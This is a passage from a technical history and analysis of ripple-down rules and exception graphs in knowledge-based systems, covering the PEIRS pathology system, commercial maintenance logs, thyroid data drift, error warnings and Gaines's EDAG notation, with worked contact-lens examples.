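PEIRS was a better test because it was a new system. It ran from 1991 to 1995 at St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney, where it wrote comments on chemical pathology results for the doctors who had ordered the tests. According to *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules*, the laboratory issued about 500 reports a day. PEIRS commented on about 100 of them, and a pathologist checked each one. A report could contain any of 200 kinds of measurement, along with the patient's last five sets of results, so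 rules could use averages and changes over time as well as single values.

A chemical pathology registrar, a doctor training in the specialty, built about 2,000 rules for PEIRS, only about 200 of them before the system went into use. In *A trade-off between domain knowledge and problem-solving method*, Compton, Ramadan and colleagues put the total at about 2,400 rules and the time at about three minutes per rule, or 120 hours in total. They say that the effort of adding a rule stayed close to constant as the knowledge base grew, and that PEIRS eventually covered about a quarter of chemical pathology. The expert needed a knowledge engineer only to set up the initial description of the data.

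PEIRS ended when the hospital installed a new information system that could not send cases to it or receive its comments, although its rules were still maintainable. *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules* describes connecting to the information system as a major issue whenever a laboratory installs the later commercial software.

### Records from commercial laboratories

Members of the PEIRS group and some associates founded Pacific Knowledge Systems to sell the method. Its software logged what users did, and Compton, Peters and colleagues analysed several years of the logs in *Experience with long-term knowledge acquisition* (2011). They found that experts kept adding rules for years and could add them very quickly, regardless of the size or age of the knowledge base. They assumed that the experts continued because changes were needed and were easy to make with the software.

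*Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules* describes one knowledge base that grew to 3,000 rules over eight years. Experts spent about 28 hours adding rules in the first year and about 10 or less in each later year. The total is at most about 98 hours, or just under two minutes per rule, which fits the reported median of a minute or two across the company's users, whose largest knowledge base had about 16,000 rules. Richards gives an average of about one minute per rule, again independent of size.

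These times are short partly because they leave out the medical thinking behind a rule. When a pathologist decides to add a rule, she has already read the report, seen that the comment is wrong and noticed what makes the patient different. She then only has to select those features on the screen. The logs are still good evidence that the software does not slow her down as the rules accumulate. A conventional rule base would need the same thinking, but it would also need a search for side effects, and on that point the nearly constant times support the method's main claim.

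The company's business grew over the same period. Richards's 2009 figures came from recent communications, and the figures for around 2021 came from documents on the company's website. The middle row covers only the sample in Compton's 2013 paper *Auto-Validation with RippleDown®*, which the company published.

| Period | Knowledge bases | Users | Patient reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| To about 2009 | about 100 | 14 laboratories | about 30 million in total |
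| April to September 2011 | 185 | 12 laboratories | over 7.5 million |
| Around 2021 | over 800 | over 90 sites | over 28 million a year |

Pacific Knowledge Systems renamed itself Beamtree in 2021. The last row shows how far the method had spread by then, but not how many of those knowledge bases laboratories still use in 2026.

None of these sources is independent. Compton discloses a small shareholding in the company, and Richards has built ripple-down systems herself. The vendor's logs are still better evidence than testimonials, since they record what people did. But they come from laboratories that bought the software and kept using it. There are no matching logs from laboratories that maintained ordinary production rules, so the vendor's logs can't replace the controlled comparison that Menzies proposed.

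Outside pathology, the record is more uneven. The British firm Ivis used the method to recommend products to online shoppers, and its customers included the supermarket chain Tesco. By 2006 its users had apparently written hundreds of thousands of rules, although the source for that figure is a personal communication. Another company, Erudine, grew to more than 70 staff by using ripple-down rules to replace old software. As the old program processed cases, a business analyst wrote rules that reproduced its output. Erudine no longer exists, reportedly because large debtors failed to pay. Compton speculates that another difficulty was that some outputs were complex, and the analyst had to construct them before writing any rule. A pathologist can choose a comment from a list, so the one-minute figure may not apply to work like Erudine's. Letting people demonstrate the right output, as the trainer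 does in Brameld and colleagues' simulated city, might reduce the difficulty.

Compton also notes that every industrial application he knows of, except the workflow language YAWL, involved a key person who had already worked with ripple-down rules. He takes this as a reason to give more people direct experience of the method. It could also mean that a project needs someone skilled to set it up, even if the experts can then maintain it alone.

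### Why the thyroid rules needed upkeep

An expert could eventually stop correcting the rules if laboratory medicine did not change. Gaines and Compton examined this with 43,472 thyroid cases from late 1979 to early 1990. They divided the cases into eight successive blocks of 5,434 and used Induct, Gaines's program for learning rules with exceptions, to build a set of rules from each. They then tested each set on all eight blocks.

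| Rules learned from block | Errors on the next block | Errors on the last block |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.34% | 12.27% |
| 2 | 5.72% | 11.72% |
| 3 | 8.15% | 11.80% |
| 4 | 6.26% | 6.70% |
| 5 | 3.85% | 3.86% |
| 6 | 3.86% | 3.39% |
| 7 | 3.79% | 3.79% |

If a laboratory had stopped updating its rules after the first block, its error rate would have risen from 4.34 per cent in the second block to 14.13 per cent in the fifth. Rules learned from later blocks lost less accuracy on the blocks that followed, and those from the sixth did slightly better on the eighth block than on the seventh. But the later rules were not simply better, since the set learned from the seventh block gave the wrong result for 30.31 per cent of the cases in the second.

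Induct also built one set of rules from all eight blocks, and these rules were wrong about only 0.46 per cent of the cases. Induct had already seen those cases, so the result is little guide to how well the rules would predict new ones, but it suggests that the blocks mostly contained different patterns of data and did not contradict one another. *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits*, by Compton, Preston and colleagues, explains that the diagnoses for a subset of 21,822 of these cases came from running the cases through Garvan ES-1, to make the diagnoses consistent. If the same is true of the whole collection, the rising errors cannot be due to changes in the doctors' opinions and must be due to changes in the patients, the tests or the way the hospital recorded them.

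In a second analysis, Gaines and Compton simulated a laboratory that kept its rules up to date. They trained Induct on the first 500 cases and tested the resulting rules on the next 500, then trained it on the first 1,000 and tested on the next 500, and so on through the decade. The rules from 1979 and 1980 predicted 1981 poorly. The error rate fell to a low level in late 1982, rose again in 1983 and 1984, with a major change in late 1984, and then declined steadily from 1985 to below 2 per cent in the most recent period.

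Gaines and Compton link the trouble in 1984 to new procedures that the hospital introduced when development of the expert system began. This weakens Menzies's use of the same system as evidence that knowledge itself keeps changing, since the new procedures may have caused some of the corrections.

The study shows why the thyroid rules needed upkeep, but it doesn't show that ripple-down rules made the upkeep easy, because a program learned the rules afresh each time and nobody maintained them by hand. Easy corrections also help less when a new procedure makes many conclusions wrong at once, because an expert who corrects cases one by one would have to work through the errors as they appeared. Gaines and Compton concluded that a laboratory needs continuous maintenance of the rules and managers who understand how a change in procedure will affect its expert system.

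### Repeated rules, case order and careless beginnings

The amount of work also depends on the order in which cases arrive and on the expert's early choices. Suppose the optician starts again with a program that recommends no lenses. Her first correction is for a patient who is young, short-sighted and not astigmatic, with normal tear production. She writes "if the patient is young, fit soft lenses".

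The rule is much too broad. Of the eight kinds of young patient in Cendrowska's table, two now get the right lenses. Two more get soft lenses when they need hard ones, and the four with reduced tear production get soft lenses when they should have none. To put this right without editing the first rule, she might build the following tree:

- Rule 0 (always true): fit no lenses.
  - *If true*, rule 1: if the patient is young, fit soft lenses.
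    - *If true*, rule 2: if tear production is reduced, fit no lenses.
      - *If false*, rule 3: if the patient is astigmatic, fit hard lenses.
    - *If false*, rule 4: if tear production is normal, fit soft lenses.
      - *If true*, rule 5: if the patient is astigmatic, fit hard lenses.
        - *If true*, rule 6: if the patient is long-sighted, fit no lenses.
        - *If false*, rule 7: if the patient is presbyopic and short-sighted, fit no lenses.

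This tree and her earlier one are both correct for all 24 patients, but this one has seven rules besides the default and eight conditions, while the earlier one had five rules and six conditions. Rules 3 and 5 are identical. She had to write the rule twice because young patients can reach only the first copy and other patients can reach only the second. The extra rules stay because nobody edits old rules.

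Real experts seem to write broad rules. The 550 rules in the rebuilt thyroid system had 731 conditions, an average of 1.3 each. This suggested to Gaines and Compton that the expert tended to make the smallest distinction that was sufficient. PEIRS rules averaged one or two conditions. Broad rules cover more cases but need more exceptions later.

The thyroid system also gives a rough idea of how many conditions are unnecessary. Induct accounted for the same 9,514 cases with 478 conditions, so the expert's version was about 50% larger than it had to be. That excess is noticeable but moderate. The comparison also puts the expert at a disadvantage, because the expert wrote each rule in response to one wrong case, while Induct could examine all the cases together.

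The shape of the trees that experts build may be one reason they repeat only a modest amount of knowledge. In *A trade-off between domain knowledge and problem-solving method*, Compton and colleagues describe these trees as extremely unbalanced and closer to a list than a tree. Most corrections replace the default, so they form one long chain of if-false links, and a case moves down the chain until a rule applies. The expert enters a rule near the end of the chain only once, and it is available to every case to which no earlier rule applied. She has to repeat knowledge when a case leaves the chain before reaching the rule it needs, as all the young patients do at the optician's rule 1. Compton and colleagues say their simulation studies found less repetition than people might expect.

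Multiple-classification rules remove some of the repetition. Richards describes a more ambitious remedy, nested ripple-down rules, in which Beydoun and Hoffmann defined each shared concept once, in its own small tree, and let other trees use it as a condition. The optician could define "unsuitable for lenses" in one tree, and adding eye infections there would change the advice in every tree that uses the concept.

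That is convenient, but it brings back the problem that ripple-down rules were designed to avoid. Beydoun and Hoffmann acknowledged that changing one concept makes it hard to keep the knowledge base consistent. If the optician adds a condition to "unsuitable for lenses" to correct the advice for one patient, she may also change it for patients she has never compared with him.

IBM made a similar trade-off in a project to clean up Indian street addresses. The researchers built a separate ripple-down tree for each part of an address, with rules that looked up words in dictionaries. They could sometimes correct an error by adding a word to a dictionary instead of writing a rule. A dictionary entry is short and applies wherever a rule uses the dictionary, but this also means its effects are not confined to one place in a tree. The rules did about as well as a commercial tool and two other methods,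 including a decision tree, on addresses from the area that supplied the training data, and much better on addresses from all over India, presumably because the people writing the rules knew what an address should look like.

Gaines and Compton suggest that a laboratory build the rules by hand while cases are scarce, then run Induct on the accumulated cases to produce a smaller set that experts can maintain in the same way. The experts would, however, have to get used to an unfamiliar tree.

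### Errors that the expert does not notice

The maintenance described so far depends on someone noticing wrong conclusions. A pathologist saw every PEIRS comment and could correct it. Commercial laboratories save more labour by sending out most reports unread, but an error in an unread report cannot lead to a new rule.

In the 2011 sample, laboratories sent out 85.4 per cent of reports without a human check, which left roughly 1.1 million for people to read in six months. Compton explains that the software counts how often a comment has appeared without the pathologist changing it. When she thinks a type of report has been right often enough, she sets the percentage that may go out automatically, and the software picks the rest at random for her to check. She can set different percentages for different parts of a report, so that a recommendation gets more scrutiny than background information.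 Pacific Knowledge Systems' *RippleDown Knowledge Builder Ver 8.1* (2019) adds a requirement that an expert review the first report of each kind.

Compton calls 85.4 per cent extremely high, and puts the published figures for complex laboratory reports at 50 to 70 per cent. The comparison needs care because his software works at a later stage than many of the others. The rate also measures how much reading the laboratory avoided, not how many of the unread reports were right. There is no agreed standard for which reports need reading. When researchers asked experts to judge the decisions of Valab, a competing system, individual experts recommended automatic release for between 75 and 95 per cent of the same reports. A count of comments the pathologist left unchanged is reassuring only if she was paying attention when she reviewed them.

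Random checks find common errors sooner than rare ones. To catch the rare ones, Compton, Preston and colleagues tried to make the program detect cases unlike those it had already handled. For each rule, the program kept a record of the values in the cases that the rule had decided. For numbers, it kept the highest and lowest. If a new case had any value outside this record, the program warned the expert to check its conclusion. If she accepted the conclusion, the program added the new value to the record. If she rejected it, she wrote a new rule, which started its own record with that case.

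They tested the idea with a simulated expert, which works as follows:

1. Induct learns a full set of rules from all the cases. These rules play the part of the expert.
2. A new ripple-down system starts almost empty and receives the cases one at a time, in random order.
3. When the system and the simulated expert disagree, the simulated expert lists the conditions it used to reach its own conclusion.
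4. It compares this list with the differences between the new case and the cornerstone case, and builds the correction from the conditions that appear in both.
5. If the lists have nothing in common, it picks one of the differences.

The thyroid data had 21,822 cases. In the usual version of the test, the simulated expert corrected every error, whether or not the program had warned about it. In a second version, the expert corrected only errors the program had warned about. In a third, the program kept its record of values for each conclusion instead of each rule.

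| Test | Share of errors with no warning | Undetected errors as a share of all cases |
|---|---|---|
| Thyroid, every error corrected | 8% | 0.2% |
| Thyroid, only flagged errors corrected | 14% | 0.4% |
| Thyroid, one record per conclusion | 52% | 1.4% |
| Chess endgames | 19% | 0.3% |
| Tic-tac-toe | 28% | 1.5% |

The second row is closest to what would happen in a laboratory that relied on the warnings, because the expert could correct only the errors pointed out to her. The system was wrong about only 2.8 per cent of cases, even though it began with almost no rules. It warned about 86 per cent of those errors and also gave unnecessary warnings on about 15 per cent of cases. The expert would therefore have to check about one case in six, and about one warning in seven would reveal an error. This is much less work than reading every case, but she may come to expect warnings to be false.

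The program misses errors because it checks whether each value is new to a rule, but not whether the combination of values is new. Suppose rule 1 in the optician's first tree, which recommends soft lenses for patients with normal tear production, has so far decided cases only for young patients, some of them short-sighted. When a presbyopic, long-sighted patient arrives, the program warns the optician because "presbyopic" is new to the rule. Soft lenses are right for this patient, so the optician accepts the recommendation. The next patient is presbyopic and short-sighted, and should have no lenses. Both values have now occurred in earlier cases, though never together, so the program recommends soft lenses without a warning.

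Compton, Preston and colleagues looked through the 47 missed errors in the first thyroid test and found that nearly all involved several slightly abnormal results that mattered only in combination. The importance of combinations also explains why tic-tac-toe went badly, since the value of one square means little without the others. The researchers considered recording pairs of values, or keeping an example of every pattern each rule had seen. Either would catch more errors, but they expected more false warnings too.

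The researchers made the test easier than real life in one respect by choosing thyroid cases from a period when the data did not appear to be changing, and then shuffling them. That was sensible for a first test, but it removed both the drift that Gaines and Compton had found and the tendency of similar cases to arrive together. The study therefore can't show whether a sudden change in procedure would set off many useful warnings, or would produce new combinations of familiar values and set off none.

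A person may do better than the simulation in another respect. In an earlier study, a human expert rebuilt 600 rules of a medical system with warnings switched on, and the program warned about every error it made. It also gave unnecessary warnings on about 40 per cent of cases, mainly because the data came from a larger pathology service and included many measurements unrelated to the thyroid. The expert said that he could dismiss most of these warnings for obvious reasons and could easily write rules to prevent them. For instance, a very high TSH level is a sign of an underactive thyroid, so the highest level yet seen is no reason to doubt that diagnosis.

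The researchers therefore proposed a second set of ripple-down rules to decide which warnings to cancel, but they had not tested it. This second set would also need maintenance, and a careless rule in it could cancel a warning that the laboratory needed.

A different kind of warning uses knowledge from elsewhere in the tree. Kang and Compton had earlier tried checking whether rules that a case never reached would also have applied to it and suggested another conclusion. They compared this to a doctor who settles on a diagnosis but is reminded of something else. The check offsets some of the isolation between branches, but it can use only rules that an expert has already written, so it cannot recognise a case that is entirely new.

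The records that produce warnings could also prevent some errors. At present an expert has to distinguish a new case only from the cornerstone cases, so her rule may still change correct conclusions for other cases. Gaines suggested early on that the program should keep every case it processes and check new rules against all of them. In the optician example, this would have exposed the problem with the rule "if the patient is young, fit soft lenses" as soon as the program had processed one young patient with reduced tears.

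### Correcting another program's answers

The expert can work on fewer cases if another program supplies the default and already gets most cases right, as in the word tagger and the invoice system described earlier. Compton describes the rules as a sort of wrapper around that program, which could be a machine-learned model or any other program that processes cases.

Ho and colleagues built the invoice system in 2009. In 2023, Guan and colleagues used the same arrangement to assess credit risk, where the learning program had too few examples of some kinds of cases. They looked at training cases the program had misclassified for this reason and added human knowledge to correct them. This division of labour makes sense because a learning program may need many examples of a rare kind of borrower, while an expert can sometimes write a rule after seeing one.

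Corrections are less contained when another program supplies the default. In an ordinary ripple-down tree, the default is a single conclusion, so an expert who corrects it knows what she is replacing. Another program can give many different answers, all of which count as the default, so she may not know which of them her correction replaces.

Suppose the optician uses her rules to correct a program trained on old records. The program recommends soft lenses for a presbyopic, short-sighted patient without astigmatism, who should not be given lenses. She adds the rule "if the patient is presbyopic and short-sighted, fit no lenses". The next patient is also presbyopic and short-sighted but has astigmatism and normal tear production. The program correctly recommends hard lenses, but her rule overrides it. She could have avoided this by adding the condition "the program recommended soft lenses",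 so that her rule changed only the recommendation she had objected to.

The condition does not protect her if the underlying program changes. After retraining, the program might recommend soft lenses for different patients, and her old exceptions would apply to answers she never reviewed. Rerunning the cornerstone cases would help her find changed conclusions, but they cover only the errors that prompted a rule, not the larger number of cases the old program handled without her help.

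RuleChef and RIMRULE, both from 2026, derive rules from language models' errors or from users' corrections. Like ripple-down rules, they turn a particular failure into an explicit rule that a person can inspect. To contain the effects of a correction, a system would also have to apply the new rule only in the context where the error occurred and check that it does not change earlier correct answers.

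## The exception graph and the meaning of a node

The branches of a ripple-down tree never rejoin, so the optician had to write the rule for astigmatism twice when she started with a careless rule about young patients. Gaines removed this restriction and several others in his exception directed acyclic graph, or EDAG, which can represent production rules, decision trees and ripple-down rules in one notation. He hoped people would find it easier to read than any of the three.

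### The parts of the graph

A node in an exception graph holds a premise, a conclusion or both. The premise may be one condition or several joined by "and", and it is true, false or unknown for a given case. A node without a premise always counts as true. Arrows lead from a node to its children, which hold further conditions or exceptions. A root is a node with no incoming arrows.

From Cendrowska's 24 cases, Gaines's program Induct produced a lens graph with eight nodes:

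| Node | Premise | Conclusion | Children |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (none) | no lenses | B |
| B | tear production normal | (none) | C, E |
| C | not astigmatic | soft lenses | D |
| D | presbyopic and short-sighted | no lenses | (none) |
| E | astigmatic | (none) | F, G |
| F | young | (none) | H |
| G | short-sighted | (none) | H |
| H | (none) | hard lenses | (none) |

Node A is the root and holds the default. B and E have no conclusions, only conditions that all the nodes below them share. Two arrows enter H, so a patient can reach it by being young or by being short-sighted. The whole graph means that the optician fits no lenses unless tear production is normal. If it is, patients without astigmatism get soft lenses unless they are presbyopic and short-sighted, and patients with astigmatism get hard lenses if they are young or short-sighted.

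The children of a node need not exclude one another. No patient satisfies both C and E, but one who is young and short-sighted satisfies both F and G. In *Structured and Unstructured Induction with EDAGs*, Gaines drew a graph for a chess endgame with 3,196 cases. The numbers on its paths add up to far more than 3,196 because one case can follow several paths. If those paths end in different conclusions, the case gets more than one, as a laboratory would want for a patient with two unrelated diseases.

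A graph can also have several roots. Gaines (*Integrating Rules in Term Subsumption Knowledge Representation Servers*, 1991) used an earlier form of the notation to solve the lens problem with two rules, three exceptions and no overall default. Astigmatic patients get hard lenses under one rule, and everyone else gets soft lenses under the other. Reduced tear production is an exception to both rules, so their branches meet at that node.

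To refuse lenses to anyone with an eye infection, the optician had to add two exceptions to her ripple-down tree, one for soft lenses and one for hard. In an exception graph, she can add one shared node and draw two arrows to it. But if she later edits that node, she changes the advice on both branches, so she loses some of the containment that made ripple-down rules safe to correct.

### Tracing a case

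Gaines gives a procedure with four steps for finding the conclusions for a case:

1. Trace every path from every root.
2. At each node on a path, if the premise is true, note the conclusion. It replaces any conclusion noted earlier on that path.
3. Stop at a false premise, or at a node with no children.
4. Assert the conclusion noted for the path, if there is one.

For a pre-presbyopic, long-sighted patient with astigmatism and normal tear production, every path starts at A, where the program records "no lenses". Each path continues to B, which is true but has no conclusion. One path then stops at C because the patient is astigmatic. The others pass through E and stop at F and G because she is neither young nor short-sighted. The program has recorded only "no lenses" on each path, which matches Cendrowska's table.

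### Reading a node from the paths above it

A person reading the graph usually has a different question from the program's. She wants to know what a particular node means, such as which patients get hard lenses. She can find this out by following the arrows backwards to the root. All the conditions along one path must be true, so she joins them with AND. Where a node has several parents, any one of them will do, so she joins the alternatives with OR. For node H this gives:

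tear production normal AND astigmatic AND (young OR short-sighted)

Gaines illustrates the method with an abstract graph whose premises and conclusions have only numbers. Four paths lead to conclusion 14. They all pass through premise 2, then through premise 10 or premise 11, and then through premise 12 or premise 13. Written out separately, the paths are:

- premise 2 AND premise 10 AND premise 12
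- premise 2 AND premise 10 AND premise 13
- premise 2 AND premise 11 AND premise 12
- premise 2 AND premise 11 AND premise 13

A case qualifies for conclusion 14 if it satisfies premise 2, at least one of premises 10 and 11, and at least one of premises 12 and 13.

The graph needs only one node for each of the five premises, while four rules would state premise 2 four times and each of the others twice. One of his chess graphs has the same shape. It covers 647 positions with a rook against a knight, and the default is that the game is safe for the side with the knight. For the game to be lost, the black king, rook and knight must be in line, and the rook must bear on both the black king and the knight. One of two conditions on the knight's distance from the kings must also hold, as must one of two conditions on the rook's distance from them. Expressing the same knowledge as production rules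 takes six rules for "lost", each repeating the three conditions about the line and the rook.

Gaines points out that reversing the arrows turns the graph into a kind of semantic network, a diagram in which arrows mean "is a" and each concept inherits the properties of those above it. In an exception graph, however, a node with two parents needs only one of them, which Gaines calls disjunctive multiple inheritance. This could mislead readers used to ordinary semantic networks, where a concept with two parents belongs to both, as a houseboat is both a house and a boat.

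### How exceptions change a node's meaning

The paths above a node show which cases can reach it, but an exception below may still replace its conclusion. Gaines therefore includes in a node's meaning the condition that the premises of its children are all false. In his abstract graph, conclusion 1 is a default with premises 3 and 4 directly below it, so its complete premise is NOT (premise 3 OR premise 4). Premises 5 to 7 are lower down and are not part of that premise.

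He considers this important for readability. If it is right, someone reading a large graph can work out what a node means from only the paths above it and its immediate children.

Another of his chess graphs shows why a node's grandchildren don't affect whether its conclusion stands. One node concludes that the game is lost. Its exception is that the game is safe if the black king is at distance 1 from the rook, and the exception to that is that the game is lost after all if the rook is at distance 1 from the white king. To find out whether the first "lost" stands, a reader needs to check only the distance between the black king and the rook. If that distance is not 1, the program never tests the second exception. If it is 1, the first exception has already replaced the first "lost", whatever the result of the second.

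#### Where the rule fails

The rule gives the wrong result on Gaines's own lens graph. The default's only child is node B, "tear production normal", so the rule implies that the default applies only to patients with reduced tear production. But the pre-presbyopic, long-sighted patient with astigmatism has normal tear production and still gets the conclusion "no lenses" from the default, because B is true for her but has no conclusion to replace it. The same is true of a presbyopic patient who otherwise matches her.

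The problem affects only two of the 24 patients, but it also occurs in the chess graphs. According to the decision tree that Gaines prints for the same data, 80 of the 647 positions have the three pieces in line and the rook bearing on the other two. These conditions are in a single node directly below the default, and that node has no conclusion. Only 34 of the 80 positions are lost. Under the rule, the default could not apply to the other 46, although "safe" is correct for all of them.

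The four steps have a different fault, which is that they can assert contradictory conclusions for the same patient. Suppose a patient is young, is not astigmatic and has normal tear production. On the path through C, the program notes "soft lenses" and then asserts it, because the exception at D does not apply. On the paths towards F and G, it stops at E because she is not astigmatic. The last conclusion noted on those paths was the default, "no lenses", so step 4 asserts that too.

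This happens to every patient who should have lenses. Each of the nine is either astigmatic or not, so at least one path stops at C or E with only the default noted. Taken literally, the steps give all nine patients both conclusions, lenses and no lenses. Ordinary decision trees avoid this problem because they have conclusions only at the ends of paths, so a path that stops early yields no conclusion. The problem arises when a node with a conclusion has branches below it, as most defaults do.

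Gaines reports that all his chess solutions are completely correct, so his software cannot have followed the four steps literally. The published descriptions are probably less exact than the program.

#### A rule that gives the right answers

Both faults disappear if a conclusion stands whenever the case reaches its node and does not go on from there to another node with a conclusion. A case reaches a root if the root's premise is true. It reaches any other node if the node's premise is true and the case has reached at least one of its parents. Gaines does not state this rule, but it agrees with Cendrowska's table for all 24 patients. A program could apply it as follows:

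```
conclusions(node, case):
    if node.premise is false of case:
        return nothing
    found = empty set
    for each child of node:
        add conclusions(child, case) to found
    if found is empty and node has a conclusion:
        add node.conclusion to found
    return found
```

The program runs this on each root and combines the results. For the young patient without astigmatism, it finds "soft lenses" below the default, so it omits the default. For the pre-presbyopic patient, it passes through B and E without finding a conclusion, so it keeps the default.

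The words "from there" matter when branches rejoin. Suppose rules A and B share an exception, but A leads to it only through an extra condition. If a case reaches the exception through B but fails that condition, the exception should replace B's conclusion and leave A's in place.

The correction makes a node slightly harder to read than Gaines promised. If all of a node's immediate children have conclusions, the reader only has to look at those children. Otherwise, she has to follow each path down to the first node with a conclusion. For the lens default, she has to look past B to C, and past B, E, F and G to H. She can still ignore everything below the first conclusion on each path, including the exception at D.

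In the abstract graph, Gaines puts conclusion 9, which has no premise, below the node with premise 2 and conclusion 2, as an example of how a case can get several conclusions. This suggests that he may have wanted a looser rule. Under the corrected rule, conclusion 9 would always replace conclusion 2, so there would be no reason to write conclusion 2. If the two are about different matters, such as a diagnosis and a reminder to repeat a test, the builder probably wants both. The program would then need a record of which conclusions compete, so that an exception replaces only a conclusion about the same matter.

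### Rules, trees and ripple-down rules as restricted graphs

Gaines shows that the older structures are exception graphs with certain features ruled out.

| Structure | Restriction | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Production rules without a default | no arrows | every rule repeats the conditions it shares with others |
| Decision tree | no rejoining; the children of a node test every value of one attribute | different routes to a conclusion need separate copies of the same tests |
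| Rules with exceptions | every node has a conclusion | a shared condition cannot have a node of its own |

In an exception graph, Cendrowska's nine lens rules become nine separate roots. The lens tree becomes a graph with two roots, because the answers "tear production reduced" and "tear production normal" are nodes and the question that separates them is not. Cendrowska could fit two abstract rules into a tree only as five paths, but an exception graph needs three nodes for them: one for each premise and one for their shared conclusion.

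Multiple-classification ripple-down rules need almost no conversion. They already form a tree in which any number of exceptions can apply at once, and the corrected rule treats them exactly as their own procedure does. Only stopping rules have to change. A node without a conclusion cancels nothing in an exception graph, so the builder has to give each stopping rule an explicit conclusion such as "no comment".

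Single-classification ripple-down rules are harder to convert, because their if-false links put the exceptions in order. In the optician's first tree, the rule recommending soft lenses for normal tear production has two exceptions. The program first tests whether the patient is astigmatic and, if so, recommends hard lenses. If not, it tests whether the patient is both presbyopic and short-sighted and, if so, recommends no lenses. If someone redraws both exceptions as children of the soft-lens node, a presbyopic, short-sighted patient with astigmatism reaches both and gets two contradictory recommendations instead of the correct one, hard lenses.

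The optician could fix this by adding "not astigmatic" to the premise of the later exception, or by drawing an arrow from the later exception to the earlier one, so that "hard lenses" becomes an exception to "no lenses" as well. Gaines used the second method in 1991 when he rebuilt ripple-down rules in KRS, his general-purpose program for storing and reasoning with knowledge. When an expert added a rule for a case that no existing rule covered, KRS made the older rule an exception to the new one. It ran 547 rules from the Garvan thyroid system this way, taking an average of 0.4 seconds per case on a Macintosh II.

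In an exception graph, each later rule needs an arrow to every earlier one, so a list of ten rules would need 45 extra arrows. A large ripple-down system would therefore make a cluttered drawing unless someone restructured it first. KRS needed far fewer arrows because it treated exceptions as transitive, so an exception to an exception automatically applied to the original rule too.

The ordering also hides conditions from the reader. When Gaines and Compton used Induct to learn ripple-down rules from the lens cases, one rule was "if the patient is short-sighted and tear production is normal, fit hard lenses". The rule doesn't mention astigmatism, and it is correct only because the program reaches it after a rule for patients with normal tear production and no astigmatism has failed. Someone reading the tree has to remember that failure, whereas in the lens graph "astigmatic" is on the path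 to "hard lenses".

Gaines adopted Compton and Jansen's idea that each node provides a context for its conclusion. In a single-classification ripple-down tree, exactly one rule decides each case, so the contexts never overlap. Contexts can overlap in an exception graph, so the builder has to make sure that they do not produce contradictory advice.

### When some facts are unknown

So far, every fact about the patient has been available. Often the optician has yet to measure something, and the program has to decide whether it needs the answer. KRS does this by crossing off possible conclusions. Gaines describes four strategies:

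1. Disregard a node with an unknown premise if one of its children is definitely true, since the child's conclusion would replace the node's own.
2. Disregard a node if another node whose premise is true has the same conclusion.
3. Keep track of sets of children of which one must be true. If all those still possible have the same conclusion, draw it.
4. Disregard a node if its conclusion is already known to be true of the case.

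The first strategy needs the same correction as before, because a true child makes no difference unless it leads to a conclusion.

Three of Cendrowska's nine rules recommend no lenses without mentioning tear production, and she based her complaint that trees require an unnecessary test on these rules. The first is for presbyopic, short-sighted patients without astigmatism. In the lens graph, such a patient will reach the soft-lens node if her tears prove normal. But the exception below that node is true of her, so the program can disregard "soft lenses". Only the exception and the default are left, and both recommend no lenses.

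The other two rules cover long-sighted patients with astigmatism who are pre-presbyopic or presbyopic. Their astigmatism rules out soft lenses, and they cannot reach the node for hard lenses because they are neither young nor short-sighted. The default therefore applies to them whatever the tear test shows.

Gaines replied to the complaint by pointing out that the same reasoning works on the ID3 tree, but the tree needs more help from the program. Suppose a young patient has astigmatism and normal tear production, and nobody has recorded her prescription. The ID3 tree tests the prescription next. Short-sighted patients get hard lenses at once, and long-sighted patients get them if they are young. The first two strategies cannot settle this case, so the program has to use the third, which depends on knowing that every patient in the table is either short-sighted or long-sighted. In the lens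 graph, "young" leads straight to "hard lenses", so the program doesn't need her prescription. With the graph, the program can decide all nine of the incomplete descriptions in Cendrowska's rules without the third strategy.

This answers the complaint about trees in principle, but does not settle which question to ask first. Take a long-sighted patient with astigmatism whose age and tear production are both unknown. She should have hard lenses only if she is young and has normal tear production, so the program cannot yet rule out either question. An optician would ask her age first, because it costs nothing and often makes the tear test unnecessary. To do the same, the program would need a cost for each question. Cendrowska mentions attempts to modify ID3 by giving each attribute a cost, but says the problem is not easy to solve for large trees.

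Gaines says the four strategies together reduce the list of possible conclusions to the logical minimum. This holds when the program classifies one individual from a list of attributes, as in the lens problem. KRS could also describe connected individuals, such as the parts of an electrical circuit, where an unknown fact about one part can affect the conclusions about another. The program would then have to track every way the unknown facts could turn out, which Gaines calls inherently intractable.

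### Exceptions and defaults in logic

For Gaines, an exception is a rule that the builder has written down. Logicians who study defaults and exceptions usually mean something less definite. A default, for them, is a statement such as "birds normally fly", which people accept without being able to list all the birds that don't. *Know your exceptions* (Sacco, Bozzato and Kutz, 2024) defines an exception as an individual that someone has good reason to exclude from a generalisation, without contradicting it.

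An exception graph has no special logic when the facts are complete, because all the exceptions are written down. Gaines notes that rules with exceptions can be expanded into an equivalent, generally larger, set of rules without them. Sacco and colleagues would see a risk in listing every exception, because a generalisation with a finished list becomes a universal law, and a single missed exception makes it false. But adding "unless something interferes" makes the law almost uninformative. The lens graph avoids the problem because the table lists every possible patient. A thyroid laboratory has no such table, so its experts have to keep adding exceptions as new cases reveal missing ones.

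Logical systems can also work out priorities that the builder of a graph has to draw. Bastiaanse and Veltman discuss three defaults in *Making the right exceptions*: adults are normally employed, students are normally not employed, and students are normally adults. In their system, it follows that an adult student is not employed, because the third default makes students exceptional adults. In an exception graph, the builder has to make the student rule an exception to the adult rule. If she leaves them as separate roots, the program will describe every adult student as both employed and not employed. When two defaults conflict and neither has priority, Bastiaanse and Veltman's system draws no conclusion on the disputed point, while an exception graph gives both answers.

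They also record exceptions separately for each default. If John is an adult without a driving licence, he is an exception to the default that adults have one, but their system still concludes that he probably has a bank account. A graph can do the same if the two conclusions are in separate nodes. If they share a node, an exception about the licence also removes the conclusion about the bank account.

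The two approaches differ most when information is missing. In default logic, a program draws the normal conclusion unless it has evidence against it, and withdraws the conclusion if such evidence arrives later. Logicians call this reasoning non-monotonic because a new fact can remove a conclusion. KRS is more cautious in its basic form. It treats a rule's unknown premise as false when deciding whether to draw the rule's conclusion, but as true when deciding whether the rule blocks another. If a patient has normal tear production and no astigmatism, but her age and prescription are unknown, KRS withholds "soft lenses" because she might be presbyopic and short-sighted. A default reasoner would recommend them, and would be right for five of the six kinds of patient who fit the description.

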